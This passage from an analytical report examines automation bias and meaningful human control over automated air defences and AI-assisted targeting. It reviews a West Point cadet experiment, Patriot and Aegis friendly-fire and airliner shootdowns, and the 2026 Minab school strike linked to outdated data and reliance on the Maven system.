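| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
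| Kept their answer when AI advice was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The paper gives two rates for changing answers and doesn't explain why. In both versions the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians did, so the comparison holds, but neither rate can be taken as how often people normally defer to a machine.

The 9.0% and 3.9% understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they are percentages of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the civilians followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and attitudes to it. These figures cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

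Kahn and colleagues call the last row of the table algorithm aversion and conclude that the cadets were as prone to it as the civilians. But the row probably includes people who kept their answer because they already agreed with the advice. If 702 people each do five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involve an AI, there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. The paper's total is 1,592, so it must include rounds in which the person and the AI agreed. If the cadets were right 77% of the time, as in practice, and the advice was right half the time, then about 38 of the row's 44 percentage points were agreement. We can therefore learn very little from the table about whether cadets reject good advice.

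The cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI adviser (6.5% of the time) as for a human analyst (6.1%). The adviser's description mattered more, with cadets changing 8.5% of their answers when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets place their trust sensibly. That may be true for real equipment, where testing is evidence of reliability, but a manufacturer's assurances could also lead them to accept a wrong label.

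### Did military training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching on AI, makes cadets less prone to automation bias, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. The civilians scored 52% when practicing, barely better than chance with two possible answers. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, but the cadets usually had good reason to keep their own answers.

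The adjustment for practice scores only partly solves this problem, because the scores are a poor measure of skill. There were five practice rounds, and someone guessing at random will get at least four right almost 19% of the time. But the cadets' skill gave them more chances to be misled, since wrong advice can only mislead a person whose first answer was right. Allowing for that would make their 8% look even better.

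Knowledge of AI does not explain the gap either. The cadets scored much higher on it, but once the analysis accounted for being at West Point, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The difference might come from military training in general, from the kind of student West Point admits, or from cadets taking a military exercise more seriously than people filling in an online survey.

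The civilians also answered three years before the cadets, in 2022, when most of them could not yet have used a modern chatbot. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. This reply is convincing for recognising aircraft, but less so for how people respond to an AI's advice. By 2025 many students had seen a chatbot confidently state something false, and civilians surveyed that year might have been just as sceptical as the cadets. Without such a group, some of the difference between cadets and civilians could be due to when they were surveyed.

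Nobody in either group faced consequences for a mistake, and real stakes could make people more or less likely to trust the machine. An operator who might kill a fishing crew may check the picture more carefully, while one who fears for the ship may be quicker to accept the label "hostile". So the study is decent evidence that these cadets followed bad advice less often than these civilians did, but only weak evidence about the reasons for the difference.

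### Which findings apply to trained crews?

Automation bias almost certainly affects trained people too. Skitka reports that a parallel NASA study found it among pilots working in pairs, and Cummings and Guerlain cite a 2001 experiment on icing in which pilots with a decision aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was right and worse when it was wrong. Trained soldiers also defer to machines, as in the two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles that killed three people in 2003. The limits on attention that Bainbridge described apply to anyone watching a screen on which little happens, however well trained they are.

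The percentages from the surveys probably don't apply to crews using real weapons. Each person did ten rounds of aircraft identification, and the cadets typically finished the whole survey in 12 minutes, too quickly for boredom or loss of skill to have much effect. The advice was also wrong about half the time, whereas a weapon an army has accepted for service should be wrong much less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. If so, a crew that has worked with a reliable weapon for months may follow its rare mistakes at a much higher rate than the 8% measured among cadets.

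Participants in both surveys gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which protected them from anchoring. A crew whose screen shows the machine's label from the start has no such protection. The surveys also couldn't measure errors of omission, because people who received no advice had no chance to correct their first answer. This is a large gap for autonomous weapons, since an operator on the loop has to notice when an attack is going wrong even if the machine's display shows that everything is normal.

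In 2025, Paul Lushenko published an experiment on trust in AI among serving U.S. military personnel. It used a conjoint survey, in which people choose between hypothetical options whose features vary. Kahn and colleagues say his work, including an earlier study of cadets with Robert Sparrow, found that military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it. Such surveys record what people say they would accept, which may differ from what they do. For example, Skitka's students followed an aid that they considered wrong almost a fifth of the time.

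Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Their cadets were 21 to 26 years old and had not yet served as officers. They recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, who may respond differently because of their age, training and experience. An army would learn more from a repeat that lasted several full shifts, used the crew's own equipment and included only a few wrong proposals.

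## What do accidents with supervised air defences show?

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that people have supervised automated air defences in combat for decades, and that at least 89 militaries use such systems. In war, their crews must decide quickly, with a machine's help, whether an aircraft is hostile, as the West Point cadets did in a survey. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators can often compare what the crew believed with what the machine recorded.

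### The Tornado that looked like a missile

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. A single switch changes it from semi-automatic mode, with the crew in the loop, to automatic mode, with the crew on the loop.

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq War, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. As the jet began to descend, a Patriot battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

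The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the inquiry, says the Patriot system mistook the Tornado for a missile because of the criteria its computer used. Patriot recognises missiles partly by their flight path, and its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

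The electronic query should have exposed the mistake. But the Tornado's equipment for answering it had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit may not have displayed a warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, which nobody had loaded into the battery's computer. If the Tornado's equipment had no power, it could not have answered a query in this code either, but the board still thought the missing codes made the accident more likely. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked full information about which aircraft were returning.

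The crew had about a minute to decide. The board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile, and the army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system. Only the crew had a chance to stop the launch, because the rules let a battery defend itself without asking headquarters.

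Of the five conditions for a working veto, the crew most clearly lacked adequate information. Training had also weakened their independent judgement, and they had little time. They did have the authority to hold fire and a working link to their missile. The crew had followed their rules, and none of the eight contributory factors the board listed was a mistake by an individual operator.

### An order that fired a missile by accident

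After Patriot shot down the Tornado, American commanders wanted a second check before it fired again. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

Some days later, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, wanted to prepare for a shot and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile switched on its seeker near the target's expected position, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on a nearby U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

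The standby arrangement was meant to give people a veto, but the director unknowingly gave the machine permission to fire. Hawley writes that the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the heat of the moment. He lacked information about the state of his own weapon, which matters as much as information about the target. The missile could still be aborted in flight, but only if somebody realised within seconds that the track was false. An army board thought there was enough evidence to realise this. Hawley considers that judgement hindsight, and doubts that the crew knew they had hit an F/A-18.

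The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The order did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to intercept.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

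On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), the official American inquiry, compared the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system.

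| Time (GMT) | Airliner, according to the tapes | What the Americans did or reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, just after take-off | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | An operator looks for it in the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | Radio warnings begin on a military frequency, and a minute later on a civilian one |
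| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a transponder code that the crew associates with Iranian F-14 fighters. One of the ship's guns jams |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain says he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away, and his superior agrees. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
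| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, an operator begins to report that it is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship fires, and a missile hits the airliner at 13,500 feet |

The captain, Will Rogers, had known of the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. For most of that time he was concentrating on the gunboats. The ship was turning at 30 knots to bring its working gun to bear, so hard that books and equipment fell off the desks in the control room.

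The airliner climbed steadily and sent a civilian transponder code. Aegis recorded both correctly. But altitude appeared only on small readouts at the operators' consoles, because the large screens that Rogers relied on couldn't show it in real time. Those screens did show the tag "F-14", which an operator had typed in.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review of the inquiry that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that to people. The crew overlooked correct measurements and misidentified the aircraft themselves, so Kahn and colleagues were not quite right to say that the crew rejected the ship's correct identification.

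### Where the fighter and the dive came from

The mistaken F-14 identification began with a real signal. An operator had selected the airliner at take-off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved toward the ship, but the equipment was still set to receive transponder replies from around Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, because someone had to change that setting by hand. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code, and that unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried it to the ship. The code appeared only briefly and did not recur, but the airliner remained labelled as an F-14.

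The crew checked an airline schedule to see whether the aircraft was civilian, but nobody found the flight in it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this to the darkness of the control room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. Crowe put the delay at 27 minutes.

Nobody has fully explained the reported dive. The navy's medical experts suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the operator who reported it to distort what he saw, which they called "scenario fulfilment". Fogarty thought the operator might also have read out distances that others took for altitudes, or confused the two himself. This is plausible because the airliner rose from about 11,000 feet to 13,000 as it came from 15 miles to 10, so the falling distances in miles could easily pass for altitudes in thousands of feet.

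The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing*, reports another theory, that a reused track number led the crew to confuse the airliner with another plane. The airliner was track number 4474 until the computer merged it with a track from the frigate USS Sides and renumbered it 4131. The old number then went to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman, so anyone who asked about 4474 would have got readings for a different plane, which was descending. Fogarty found no two tracks with the same number and ruled out such a mix-up. But his timeline records an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds, two minutes before the shot, and getting an aircraft 110 miles away that was flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, but its speed was about 380. The similar speeds might be a coincidence, but they give the theory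 more support than Fogarty's dismissal suggests.

The crew's memory was unreliable. Several remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced that figure to the airliner's wreckage, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Crowe initially told the public that the plane had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

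### Who could have stopped the shot?

Rogers could have held fire, and he did so at 20 miles. His principal adviser on air threats, who sat beside him, had a console that showed the airliner climbing. But this officer was also handling the radio reports to headquarters, and he passed on the operators' report of a dive without checking his console. He told investigators that he had worked with the operators and had no reason to doubt them. He had been the air-warfare coordinator until Rogers moved him to the adviser's role and a much less experienced officer replaced him. General George Crist of U.S. Central Command, who also reviewed the inquiry, thought this change had removed a check on the operators' reports.

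The task force commander in the Gulf could have refused permission, but he had no time to verify what the Vincennes told him, so his agreement relied on the ship's own information. Three other crew members supported the report of a dive, but Crowe wasn't sure that they had reached that conclusion independently. The one dissenter in the control room, who had seen the aircraft climbing, called out "possible COMAIR", navy shorthand for a commercial flight. Rogers acknowledged him by raising a hand.

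On the Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members thought the aircraft was a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. The ship's captain independently judged that it was no threat, partly because it gave off no fighter radar signals and was not going to pass close to his ship. The published timeline includes no message telling the Vincennes any of this. The case of the Sides shows that a trained crew could judge the aircraft correctly with similar equipment and the same few minutes, although the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the aircraft was flying toward the Vincennes, whose captain was in a gunfight, and not toward the Sides.

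The failures on the Vincennes were therefore in information and independent judgement. The link worked, and the crew had the authority to refuse. Time was short, but the airliner took about a minute and a half to fly from 20 miles to 10, and reading an altitude twice takes a few seconds.

Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. Crowe thought the altitude probably would not have settled the matter, because an attacker can also climb, fly in a civilian corridor and send a civilian code. Their disagreement depends partly on how sure a captain should be before firing. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark, which did not fire back, and killed 37 sailors. If all lives count equally, and a hostile aircraft would kill 37 people while an airliner carries 290, firing saves lives on average only when the aircraft is at least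 89% likely to be hostile. If the attack would sink the cruiser and kill 360 people, roughly its whole crew, the threshold falls to 45%. Crowe may be right if the lower threshold applies, but at the higher one a climbing aircraft with a civilian code should not have been fired on.

### How the army prepared its Patriot crews

Hawley was not surprised by the two Patriot accidents. In 1992 he had drafted a paper warning the army about relying on automatic mode, and a senior member of the team that investigated the accidents later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley has an obvious interest in this account, but he claims only that experts like him can predict the kinds of errors people will make with automation, not when or how often.

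The engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were unlikely to be flying. Patriot works in lower and much more crowded airspace. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which the crew could influence an attack.

Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War made the army overconfident, and it then assigned less experienced crews and gave them less training. Training concentrated on certifying soldiers for duty, largely through rote drills. Crews learned the correct sequence of actions but had little practice in deciding whether the computer was wrong. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found much the same problem. The battery's crew had practised recognising generic threats but not false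 alarms. Routine personnel moves also took soldiers out of these jobs before they had become highly skilled.

In 2004 the general in charge of the army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answers, in effect, that nobody can do this reliably. He argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever the rules require, and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate for such a job.

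The army accepted that Patriot can be wrong, added oversight to the chain of command, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the training was not much longer than before, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

### Did the software set the crews up to fail?

Ding looks further back, to how the military bought its software. Under the "waterfall" method, the military fixes its requirements at the start, and a contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. Its users get a say mostly at the end, when major changes are too expensive.

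His best evidence concerns how the Aegis display showed altitude. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with similar equipment in Vietnam, argued unsuccessfully for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, operators on the Vincennes had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and work out the change themselves. Jaffe recalls that the navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. After visiting a mock-up of the control room, Crowe recommended that the navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

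The tests were also too easy. Congressional auditors found that crews in Aegis trials could work out roughly where the test threats would come from, when, and of what type. The auditors released their report three weeks after the shooting but had done most of the work before it. Crews don't learn to recognise an airliner from tests in which they expect an attack and always get one.

Ding's account of Patriot relies on a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. The system for recognising friendly aircraft had already performed poorly in training exercises, and the panel wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Tests had also shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the army neither corrected this fault nor covered it in training.

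This is strong evidence that the crews inherited known problems, but weaker evidence for Ding's wider theory that a different method of buying software would have prevented the accidents. An RCA employee with combat experience proposed the right indicator, and his boss turned him down. Tests revealed the Patriot faults, and the army accepted them. In both cases somebody with authority had the necessary information and did not act on it, which can happen under any method of development. Ding's example of the better method is a tool that the Air Force used to schedule flights out of Kabul in 2021. It worked well in a huge evacuation, but it did not have to distinguish friends from enemies.

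Operator error also partly explains the Vincennes accident, since a glance at a console would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. Ding himself cites a report that the ship's tactical action officer was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. An indicator on the large screen would have made the mistake harder to miss, but it would not have removed the "F-14" tag.

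Operator error explains much less about the Tornado accident, since another crew with the same training would probably have fired too. The F/A-18 accident falls in between. The tactical director made a mistake about the mode, but an arrangement that commanders had improvised a few days earlier made that mistake easy. So Hawley and Ding explain the Patriot accidents better, while the Vincennes accident required both a poor display and a crew that stopped checking it.

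### Has supervision become a formality?

Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems worldwide and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft, including the one that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. They conclude that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, and that their role is now both minimal and "impossibly complex". They also argue that armies have come to accept this role without ever deciding to, and that this acceptance undermines efforts to write meaningful human control into international law.

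In their view, human control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, and can question the machine's choice. The crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three. In the F/A-18 case, human control was little more than a formality, because the person who set off the attack didn't know he was doing so.

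The catalogue shows what these systems can do automatically, but not how often crews let them do it. Bode and Watts also chose their four detailed cases from among failures, so those cases can't show that supervision is usually meaningless. Comparing Patriot with Aegis helps test that claim, because Aegis is also highly automated but crews have supervised it more closely.

Paul Scharre, a former Ranger, compares the Aegis and Patriot systems in his book *Army of None*. By his account, Aegis crews spend a lot of time practising with the settings that the captain chooses before a mission. They treat the automation as a way of carrying out the captain's intentions, whereas Patriot crews had learned to trust it. The ship's missiles also can't fire until somebody turns a physical switch. Rogers had to turn a key before launching, while on the Patriot battery the order to get ready was enough to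 launch a missile.

The comparison counts against the claim that automation inevitably reduces operators to a formality, because two services of the same military used highly automated weapons and gave their crews very different roles. It also shows the limits of close supervision. The crew of the Vincennes had real control over the decision to fire. They labelled the aircraft, discussed it, warned it repeatedly, asked a superior for permission and turned a key. But they acted on false information, and they killed about a hundred times as many people as the two Patriot accidents did.

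The comparison can't show which system is safer. A cruiser has a large crew and a captain who lives aboard with the weapon, while a Patriot battery on land may have to distinguish its targets from many friendly aircraft. Ballistic missiles also leave less time to respond than most aircraft do.

### Tehran in 2020 and the Red Sea in 2024

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. Iranian investigators reported that the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign it with north, so the airliner's direction on the display was wrong by more than 100 degrees and the plane seemed to be approaching Tehran rather than leaving it. By their account, the operator tried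 to reach a command centre, got no answer and fired without permission.

When the link to headquarters failed, the rules required the operator to hold fire, but the launcher could still fire without approval. This account comes from Iran, the state responsible for the deaths, and Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, rejected it as incomplete. Canada's investigators put more of the blame on senior officials, who had left the airspace open to airliners. Nothing in Iran's account indicates that software chose the target. The machine showed the target in the wrong direction because people had set it up incorrectly, and a person decided to shoot.

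The navy's closer supervision failed again on 22 December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. The jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The ships had been fending off drones and missiles from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and the cruiser's crew mistook the returning jet for an anti-ship missile. They also fired at a second F/A-18 and missed.

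The navy's investigation found that the ship's equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had not been working properly, that the captain had lost track of the situation, and that his team had not corrected him. It judged his decision to fire unreasonable. As with the Tornado, the equipment failed to recognise a friendly aircraft, which then looked like an enemy missile. But the Gettysburg's crew should have expected their own carrier's jets to return, and the ship had much better communications than the Patriot battery in Kuwait. Like Rogers, its captain had the authority to refuse and people around him who could have helped.

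### Friendly fire without a known machine error

Not every friendly-fire shootdown is evidence about automation. On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three U.S. F-15E fighters, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and left the cause to be determined by an investigation.

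No official finding appears to have been released on what brought down the three US F-15s over Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* described a Kuwaiti Patriot as the consensus culprit and discussed its software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited unnamed sources who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* described damage consistent with a missile from behind, and reported that neither government had confirmed which weapon was involved. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, with entries up to September 2026, lists the three jets as friendly fire losses.

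If a fighter pilot shot them down, a person chose the targets from a cockpit, and we can learn little from the accident about how people supervise automated air defences. Until an official finding comes out, the accident should not count as evidence for either side of the argument.

The same caution applies to an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that CENTCOM's preliminary investigation blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Pilots and gunners shot at their own side long before computers helped them choose targets, so some friendly fire would happen without automation.

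### How often do the crews get it right?

These accidents show how supervision fails but don't establish how often it does. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003, or 18%. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, by including an American F-16 pilot's destruction of a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft. Patriot never fired in that incident, so Hawley's count is the better measure of wrong attacks. However, 11 engagements are too few for a reliable rate. Even if every engagement carried the same independent risk, two errors in 11 would be consistent with a true rate between about 2% and 52%.

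Both counts also start at or near the moment of firing, so they leave out every target that the machine proposed and the crew refused. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the invasion, and Patriot batteries must have tracked many of them without firing. Some crews may have overruled a wrong label, but such decisions rarely lead to a public inquiry.

A count of wrong shootings leaves out the encounters in which warships held fire, whether they ended safely or nearly caused a collision. Fogarty's report gives some idea of how many there could be. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one air-traffic centre near the Gulf in one week of July 1988, and American warships regularly had to judge whether an approaching aircraft was dangerous. On 2 July the USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 without firing. A month earlier the USS Halyburton had ordered a British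 Airways flight to turn, and the airliner nearly hit another civilian plane.

It also leaves out failures to fire. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software made it miss an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. The software caused that failure, not a false veto, but it shows how many people can die when a defence doesn't shoot. A fair assessment of the crews would compare the 293 people who died on the Airbus, the Tornado and the F/A-18 with the people these defences saved, and count how many in each group died or survived because of the operator. Nobody has published the figures for that.

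## How have civilians and civilian infrastructure been harmed despite human approval?

Much of what determines who dies in a strike on a building happens before anyone is asked to approve it. Someone has recorded, perhaps years earlier, what the building is used for. Software has put it on a list with hundreds of others, and a commander has set the number of civilian deaths the army will accept. The person who approves the strike usually has more time than an air-defence crew and can call on a staff of analysts, but by then a mistaken target can look just like a correct one.

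### Checking a target against its own record

A target record becomes outdated when a building's use changes and nobody updates the database. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of the buildings in a database change use each year. Of 1,000 records last checked a year ago, about 10 are now wrong. After ten years without a check, about 96 are wrong, though not all of those buildings will have become civilian. Software that ranks these targets can work as designed and still recommend all 96.

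If a target's database entry is outdated, a reviewer who confirms the target by opening that entry has almost no chance of catching the mistake (d in the earlier model is close to zero). Taking longer or adding reviewers who use the same database does not change this. Only outside evidence, such as a recent photograph, can expose the error.

People approved strikes on the wrong targets long before armies used AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then the CIA director, told Congress that his officers had been looking for a Yugoslav arms agency and got its location wrong. The military then checked the target against its databases, which still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. An intelligence officer questioned the location but didn't manage to stop the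 strike. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (Michigan Public, 2026), published four days after the attack, reports about 165 deaths, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) reports at least 175.

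Even the Iranian figures conflict. PressTV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) counts 168 civilians in all, while a CNN article in Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media as counting 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. Someone may have mistaken the total for the number of children, since PressTV is a state broadcaster and its total of 168 is closer to the other counts than 182 is.

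The building once belonged to the neighboring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence was built between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a similar analysis, which found that separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that a play area was visible in Google Earth images from 2017. Officials told The New York Times that the building had not always been a school, and it is unclear when classes began. Many of the pupils probably came from families with ties to the Guard, but that did not make them military targets.

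WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reported in March that U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, took the coordinates for the strike from outdated data, according to people briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry. On this account, the missiles hit the building the planners had chosen, but the planners were wrong about what it was.

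In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). One analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, so the strike's planners never received the correction. The Pentagon had also cut roughly 90% of the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it examined the Minab site before the attack.

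The third failure the officials described was too much reliance on the Maven Smart System. Staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Some at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab record. If this account is right, the staff made an error of omission.

Erfan's headline overstates the case against AI, because the officials described AI as one of three failures and the Pentagon has published no findings. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Semafor says reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared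 new satellite pictures with old ones.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. But "supported" can mean that an algorithm picked out the target, or only that an officer used the software to pass an existing target up the chain of command. American databases had listed the Minab compound as a military site for years, so nobody needed an algorithm to find it.

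*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) connects the strike to Maven's accuracy at recognising objects, which fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data published in 2024. Nothing published so far suggests that Maven misread a picture of the school, so even a perfect image classifier would have made no difference unless somebody had given it a recent picture of the building.

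CNN's and Bloomberg's sources disagree about the warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) reports that three people told CNN that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly flagged old intelligence for rechecking, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Bloomberg reports that staff waited for a warning that never came. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in a different program from Maven, or if they flagged only the age of a record and not the changes at the site. Better warnings would have helped the people Bloomberg describes, but probably not people who were already ignoring them.

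| Claim about Minab | Basis for it |
| --- | --- |
| The strike hit a school and killed more than 150 people | Images of the site, and reports from both countries |
| The building had been separate from the base for about ten years | Satellite images that several news organisations examined |
| American missiles hit it because the target data were outdated | People briefed on the preliminary inquiry |
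| An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 | Unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg |
| Staff expected Maven to catch stale data | Unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg |
| Officials ignored warnings to check old intelligence | Three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN |
| Maven's algorithms picked out the school as a target | No public evidence |

### Was there time to check?

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. That fits the opening day, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Working all 24 hours, the one remaining member of Central Command's civilian-harm team would have had less than a minute and a half to spend on each target. A team of ten working eight-hour shifts would have had less than five minutes.

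The building in Minab had stood in the same place for years, so anyone at Central Command could have compared two satellite pictures of it in 2018, in 2022, or the week before the war. The check would have taken an analyst some time, but the army would have lost nothing by waiting for the result. The pace of the first day is therefore a weaker excuse for the strike than it seems.

The mistake was harder to catch than it looks in hindsight. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch, but the analysts had a long list of sites to keep current and no reason to start with this one. Without a rule requiring a new picture for old records before a strike, each reviewer could reasonably assume that someone else had looked. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that it was still unclear who had failed to verify the data.

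### What changed after Minab

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence on a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. It may well catch some stale records, but it can only compare the data it has, and the analyst's 2019 note was in an unconnected system. The function could also worsen staff's overreliance on Maven. Some trusted it to catch old data before it had a function for doing so, and now they have more reason to skip the check themselves.

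The Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March, which gives it long-term status in the budget. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after a strike kills many civilians.

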